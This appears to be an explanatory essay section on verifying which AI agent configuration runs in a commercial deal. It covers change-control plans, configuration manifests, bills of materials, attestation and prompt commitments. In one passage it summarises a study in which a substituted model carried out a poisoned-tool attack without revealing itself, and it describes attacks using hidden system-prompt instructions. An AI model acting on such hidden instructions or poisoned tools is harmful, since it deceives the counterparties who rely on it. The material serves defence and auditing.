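Regulators of medical devices face the same choice between forbidding all changes and allowing any. Manufacturers normally have to ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a new review before making certain changes to a marketed device, which is slow for software they keep retraining. In 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve planned changes in advance, according to RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance*.

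The current guidance for devices that use AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a reissue of a text that the FDA first finalized in December 2024. Its recommendations aren't binding. A manufacturer submits the plan together with the device, and once the agency has authorized both, it can make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each. The plan has three parts:

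1. A description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them. As the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, this includes acceptance criteria set in advance.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

One example in the guidance is software that examines skin lesions. Suppose the plan allows the maker to retrain the software on new photographs as long as it still finds at least 95 percent of the melanomas in a fixed test. Under the plan, the maker can sell a retrained version that finds 96 percent but not one that finds 93 percent. A change that fails the plan's criteria or lies outside the plan needs a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

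CertClaim's contracts list configurations that already exist, because the auditor has to run each of them before it can test a service. The FDA's plans can permit a version that nobody has built yet, because they describe the change and the test it has to pass. The manufacturer proposes the list of permitted changes and the agency reviews it. To keep plans from becoming too broad, the FDA recommends only a "limited number" of changes in each, according to FDA Law Blog.

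The comparison is limited because the FDA wants to know whether a device is still safe and effective, not whether it is still the same model. Retraining could change every weight in the skin program and still comply with the plan. The supplier of the bolts might accept that kind of promise, but a customer who had paid for model X would not.

The furniture maker could combine the two approaches by listing its current configurations in the contract and adding a rule for new ones, such as "We may adopt an update to X if its cancellation rate in test negotiations is within 2 percentage points of the original's, and we will announce the update before the next deal." A marketplace could run the test and add the new configuration to the list.

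This works only if the furniture maker learns about the update in time, and a company that rents its model may not. Medical devices built on generative AI have the same problem. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that updates to the underlying model may change these devices. Another company often controls that model. In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy and asks for comments by October 19. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* reports that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own.

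Some of the 26 questions in *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) are about master files for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build. A master file lets the maker of a component give the FDA confidential details directly, so that a device manufacturer can refer to them without seeing them. A marketplace for agents could accept similar files. X's developer would register each update there before releasing it, and the furniture maker's contract could permit the registered updates that pass the marketplace's test.

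## Writing the configuration down and binding an agent to it

Someone has to write each configuration down before a contract can list it as permitted or a marketplace can approve it. In software engineering, a manifest is a file that lists the exact contents of a package. The purchasing agent can have a manifest that lists the contents of its configuration.

Suppose X is an open-weight model that a hosting company (the host) runs on its servers, and the furniture maker runs the harness. The furniture maker completes the manifest before the first message, signs it, and sends its hash to the supplier along with the statement "I run model X". If the contract permits several configurations, it lists one hash for each.

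### A manifest for the purchasing agent

| Component | Entry | Form | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The 8-bit file of X, and how its maker produced it | Hash | Anyone can hash the public file; only the host knows what its server loaded |
| Tokenizer and chat template | One version of X's public repository | Hash | The auditor, from the logged token IDs |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, then top-p 0.95 | Exact value | The host; an auditor can test it statistically |
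| Reasoning | On | Exact value | The host |
| Output limit | At least 25,000 tokens | Range | The auditor, from the logged requests |
| System prompt | Secret text, with marked gaps for the date and the order | Hash with a random number mixed in | An arbitrator who sees the text |
| Harness | Keep every message to and from the supplier; cut tool results older than ten turns to 500 tokens; retry only unreadable output; stop after 200 turns | Rule | The auditor, by replay |
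| Tools | Names, descriptions and permissions | Hash | The auditor, from the logged requests |
| Document index | The version of June 1, with its search settings | Hash | An auditor who has a copy |
| Notes from earlier deals | Their text when the deal began | Recorded input | The furniture maker; others only if they have the earlier logs |
| Tool outputs and search results | Full text | Recorded input | The outside service, if it signs its answers |
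| Supplier's messages | Full text, signed | Recorded input | Both parties |
| Routing | X at every step, with no substitute | Rule | The host, which labels each response |
| Changes while the model runs | None: no steering vectors, added adapters or rewritten prompts | Exact value | The host |
| Hardware, serving software and batch size | Logged for each request | Recorded input | The host |
| Duration | From the first message until delivery | Rule | Both parties |

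The manifest's entry for changes at run time has to contain the word "none", because if the manifest left out steering vectors, a host that used one wouldn't contradict it. Rules also have to be specific enough to replay. An auditor can check whether the harness cut a tool result to 500 tokens, but not whether it "trimmed old material sensibly".

The manifest contains no promise about how often the agent cancels, but the contract can include one and cite the manifest for the conditions under which the promise applies.

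### Two disputes the manifest settles and one it doesn't

Suppose the supplier suspects that the furniture maker told its agent to cancel if steel became cheaper. The furniture maker gives an arbitrator the secret prompt, and the arbitrator checks it against the manifest and the requests the host received. The prompt contains the instruction, so although the agent did run X, the furniture maker can no longer blame the cancellation on a quirk of the model.

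In another version of the deal, the prompt is harmless, but the agent promised in its second message not to cancel and then seemed to forget. The auditor replays the harness and finds that the promise was missing from the context when X chose to cancel. The manifest requires the harness to keep every message, so the agent was running outside its stated configuration. The furniture maker is responsible for this, even if a bug caused it and X made every decision.

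Suppose that the prompt, the replay and the host's labels all match the manifest, but the supplier suspects that the host secretly served the cheaper model Y. In the earlier example, X cancels with probability 0.090 and Y with 0.300, so a cancellation is 3.3 times as likely under Y. If the supplier had believed that one host in 20 makes this substitution, the cancellation should raise its estimate to about 15 percent. That may justify an audit, but it doesn't prove the substitution. The manifest can't settle the dispute because it records only which file the host should have loaded.

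### Bills of materials and agent cards

The furniture maker could record most of this in an existing file format. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. Companies use it to check whether they are running a component with a newly discovered flaw, and several groups have extended it to AI.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements for such documents. It includes the model's name, version, producer, lineage and hash, the system's components, and how data flows between them. Authors who don't have the model file write "unknown" for the hash, which will be the usual entry for closed models. The list has no element for the system prompt or the sampling settings. The group considered adding an element for how autonomously a system acts but decided against it.

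CycloneDX and SPDX are two widely used formats for these lists. For CycloneDX 1.7, the *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* recommends identifying a model by the commit hash of its repository, which specifies one exact version, and listing every quantized file separately. The official field names, listed in the *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy*, cover the number format, the context length and the chat template. The taxonomy has a heading for prompts but no fields under it yet, and it has no field for temperature or top-p. Providers can add their own fields, but two providers might then record the same setting differently. One of the sample values for the number format is `q4_k_m`, a label that Liu and Tsai found too vague to rebuild a file from, so the manifest still needs the hash.

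CycloneDX announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026. It adds fields for what an agent may do, which tools it may call and where a human has to approve, alongside a record of what the agent actually does. SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 in January, with new sections for services, hardware and operations. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists AI agent security among the plans for the next candidate.

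Drafts written specifically for agents still leave gaps. The example in OWASP's *AgBOM with CycloneDX*, a work in progress from a software security foundation, lists the tools, memory service and model name (`gpt-4-32k`) of an agent that summarizes financial information, but no prompt, sampling settings or hash of the weights. For closed models, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes replacing the hash with a certificate from the company that serves the model, which would tie the model ID to a fixed version of the service. The certificate is only a concept so far, and no software exists to produce it.

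Most of these omissions do little harm when the goal is to find vulnerable components, because a software library's flaws don't depend on the model's sampling temperature. The omissions matter more to a supplier who wants to know how an agent will behave.

An agent card, a small file defined by the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, also describes an agent to other agents. Version 1.0 came out in April 2026, and more than 150 organizations support it, according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026). specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields as the agent's name, description, version, network interfaces, capabilities, input and output types, and skills. The card has no required or optional field for the model, the prompt or the sampling settings.

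This fits the protocol's design, since the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes the principle of "Opaque Execution", which means that agents can work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work. Cards can be signed digitally, and the protocol allows extensions, so a marketplace could define an extension that adds the manifest's hash. The purchasing agent's card would then point to a full CycloneDX document.

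### A run table from climate research

Researchers who compare agents also have to state what they ran. *SCIEXAM FOR ENSO* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve agent systems six hours each to build a mathematical model of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. It describes its results as comparisons of complete systems, not of language models alone.

The paper's run table lists the exact harness release for every system, such as Claude Code 2.1.270 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Codex 0.154.0 for GPT-6 Astra, and shows how each system accessed its model. Six used OpenRouter, which can send the same request to different hosts, so the researchers pinned one host for each and allowed no fallback. Elsewhere the paper gives the reasoning effort (medium for the six systems on subscriptions, the host's default for the rest) and the software versions in the shared container. The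 released code and data contain every prompt word for word, the harness, the graders and the final El Niño models, with checksums (hashes for detecting changes) that identify the components.

Without the table, readers would also miss that Claude Fable 5.1, which scored highest at 0.515, ran on a newer release of Claude Code than Claude Opus 5, which scored 0.440. The newer release may not have affected the scores, but with one run per system, the scores alone cannot rule out an effect.

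The table is still incomplete by the manifest's standard. It gives no sampling settings, dated model versions or number formats for the hosted open-weight models, and "the host's default" may change. The rule against fallback covers only the OpenRouter systems, so the table doesn't show whether any of Fable 5.1's requests went to an Opus model, though a climate task probably triggers few fallbacks, if any. Even so, half a page of disclosure like this would have answered many of the questions that other harness comparisons leave open.

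### Checking what is running

To settle the dispute over model Y, the supplier needs evidence from the host's server. Attestation provides it by having a machine report what it has loaded, in a form that an outsider can check. With suitable hardware, this takes three steps:

1. A security chip, or a protected part of the processor, records a hash of each program before it starts. The serving program then hashes the weights file as it loads it. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
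2. The auditor sends a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with the measurements, using a key that never leaves the chip. The number prevents the host from passing off an old report as a new one.
3. The auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurements with the manifest.

The bolt deal would need one report from the host, which holds the weights, and another from the furniture maker, which runs the harness. The host's server would also have to sign every answer with a key tied to its report. Otherwise the host could attest one server and answer from another. The system prompt needs a separate check on each request, because the harness could change the prompt between requests without restarting.

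Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose a system for agents that deal with other organizations. Before the agent's model runs, the system's software monitor compares the model, a web search tool and a SHA-256 hash of the system prompt with approved values. It refuses the request if any of them differs.

Nguyen and Husain tested this in a simulation of eight organizations whose agents handle student records. They tried each attack with five models and five wordings, three times each. The table shows how often the attack failed.

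| Unauthorized change | Attacks stopped without the check | Attacks stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 0% | 100% |
| A search tool that returns false content | 81% | 100% |
| A hidden instruction in the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

The perfect scores follow from the design, since comparing a value with the approved one catches every change to that value. The scores without the check are more informative. Models often refused to cooperate with a poisoned tool, but when the attacker swapped in GPT-3.5-Turbo, it did the job and gave no sign of the change, so a supplier can't rely on a substitute model's behavior to reveal the swap.

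The simulation has several limits, most of which Nguyen and Husain acknowledge. All eight organizations run in one process on one computer, and the checks are plain comparisons within that process, not signed reports. Someone who controlled the computer could make it report the approved values, and the prototype doesn't use a security chip to prevent this. The monitor identifies the tool by its module and function name, so it presumably wouldn't detect a change to the code that kept both names. Several of the models are closed, so the model check can't use a hash of their weights.

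The monitor also checks the configuration only once, when a request first enters the network, and doesn't check other agents that the request reaches later. In the bolt deal, a check of the first message would not detect a model swap two days later. The supplier should therefore require a new report with every message that places or cancels an order. Software checks are fast enough for this, since ATI's checks took about 174 microseconds in total for a request with one tool call.

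Nguyen and Husain have also released a software package in which the calling agent sends a signed report that the other organization can check. Their results come from the simulation, not from this package. The agent's own host still supplies the measurements, and the agent's own organization decides which values count as approved. The supplier would see a hash of the purchasing agent's prompt and learn that the furniture maker had approved the prompt, but would not see its text.

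### Secret prompts and secret safeguards

The furniture maker has a good reason to hide its prompt, which may contain the highest price it will pay. Other companies hide theirs because competitors could copy them or attackers could search them for weaknesses. Operators hide routing rules and safeguards for similar reasons. But an auditor needs to see these components to compute a reference policy from them.

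A cryptographic commitment solves part of this problem. It fixes a secret text without revealing it:

$$C = H(r \,\|\, s)$$

Here *s* is the system prompt, *r* is a random 256-bit number, the two bars mean that one follows the other, and *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256. The furniture maker puts *C* in the manifest and keeps *r* and *s* private. In a dispute, it gives both to the arbitrator, who recalculates the hash. The furniture maker can't present a different prompt, because it would need another pair of *r* and *s* with the same hash, and nobody knows how to find one.

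The random number *r* matters because a plain hash of a prompt, like the one ATI compares, can reveal the secret. Suppose the supplier knows the whole prompt except the price limit, which must be between $5.00 and $50.00 per hundred bolts. The supplier can hash the prompt with each of the 4,501 possible whole-cent prices and see which hash matches, which takes a laptop less than a second. If *r* were included in the hash, the supplier would also have to guess a 256-bit number.

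The furniture maker must send *C* before the deal, and it must send only one *C* per deal. Otherwise it could commit to ten prompts and later reveal the most innocent one. The contract should also treat a refusal to reveal the prompt as a breach, since committing to a prompt doesn't ensure that it will be revealed.

Committing to each paragraph of the prompt separately would let the furniture maker reveal its cancellation policy and keep its price limit secret. But the supplier wants to know that no instruction anywhere in the prompt encourages cancelling, and it can't learn this from one revealed paragraph, because a hidden one may override it.

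An auditor can't judge whether the prompt is harmless while it stays secret. The commitment also doesn't prove that the agent used this prompt. Proving that takes attestation or the host's copy of the requests. Even an arbitrator who reads the full prompt may have to run X with it to learn its effect. For example, "Always get the lowest price available" doesn't mention cancelling, but it could make X cancel more often.

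A marketplace could do this before the deal. It would read the prompt in confidence, run the full configuration through 3,000 test negotiations, and sign a statement such as "With the prompt behind this commitment, the agent canceled 9 percent of agreed orders." The figure would be accurate to within about one percentage point, and the supplier would get it without learning the price limit. The supplier would have to trust the marketplace to test fairly and keep the prompt secret.

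The furniture maker can't commit to a routing rule or safeguard that it has never seen, so the model's operator would have to make that commitment. The operator could include in every response a commitment to its current rules that changes only when the rules change. An arbitrator could then see whether the operator had declared a change between the agreement and the cancellation. To learn what changed, the arbitrator would need the rules themselves, including any classifier that decides which requests go to another model.
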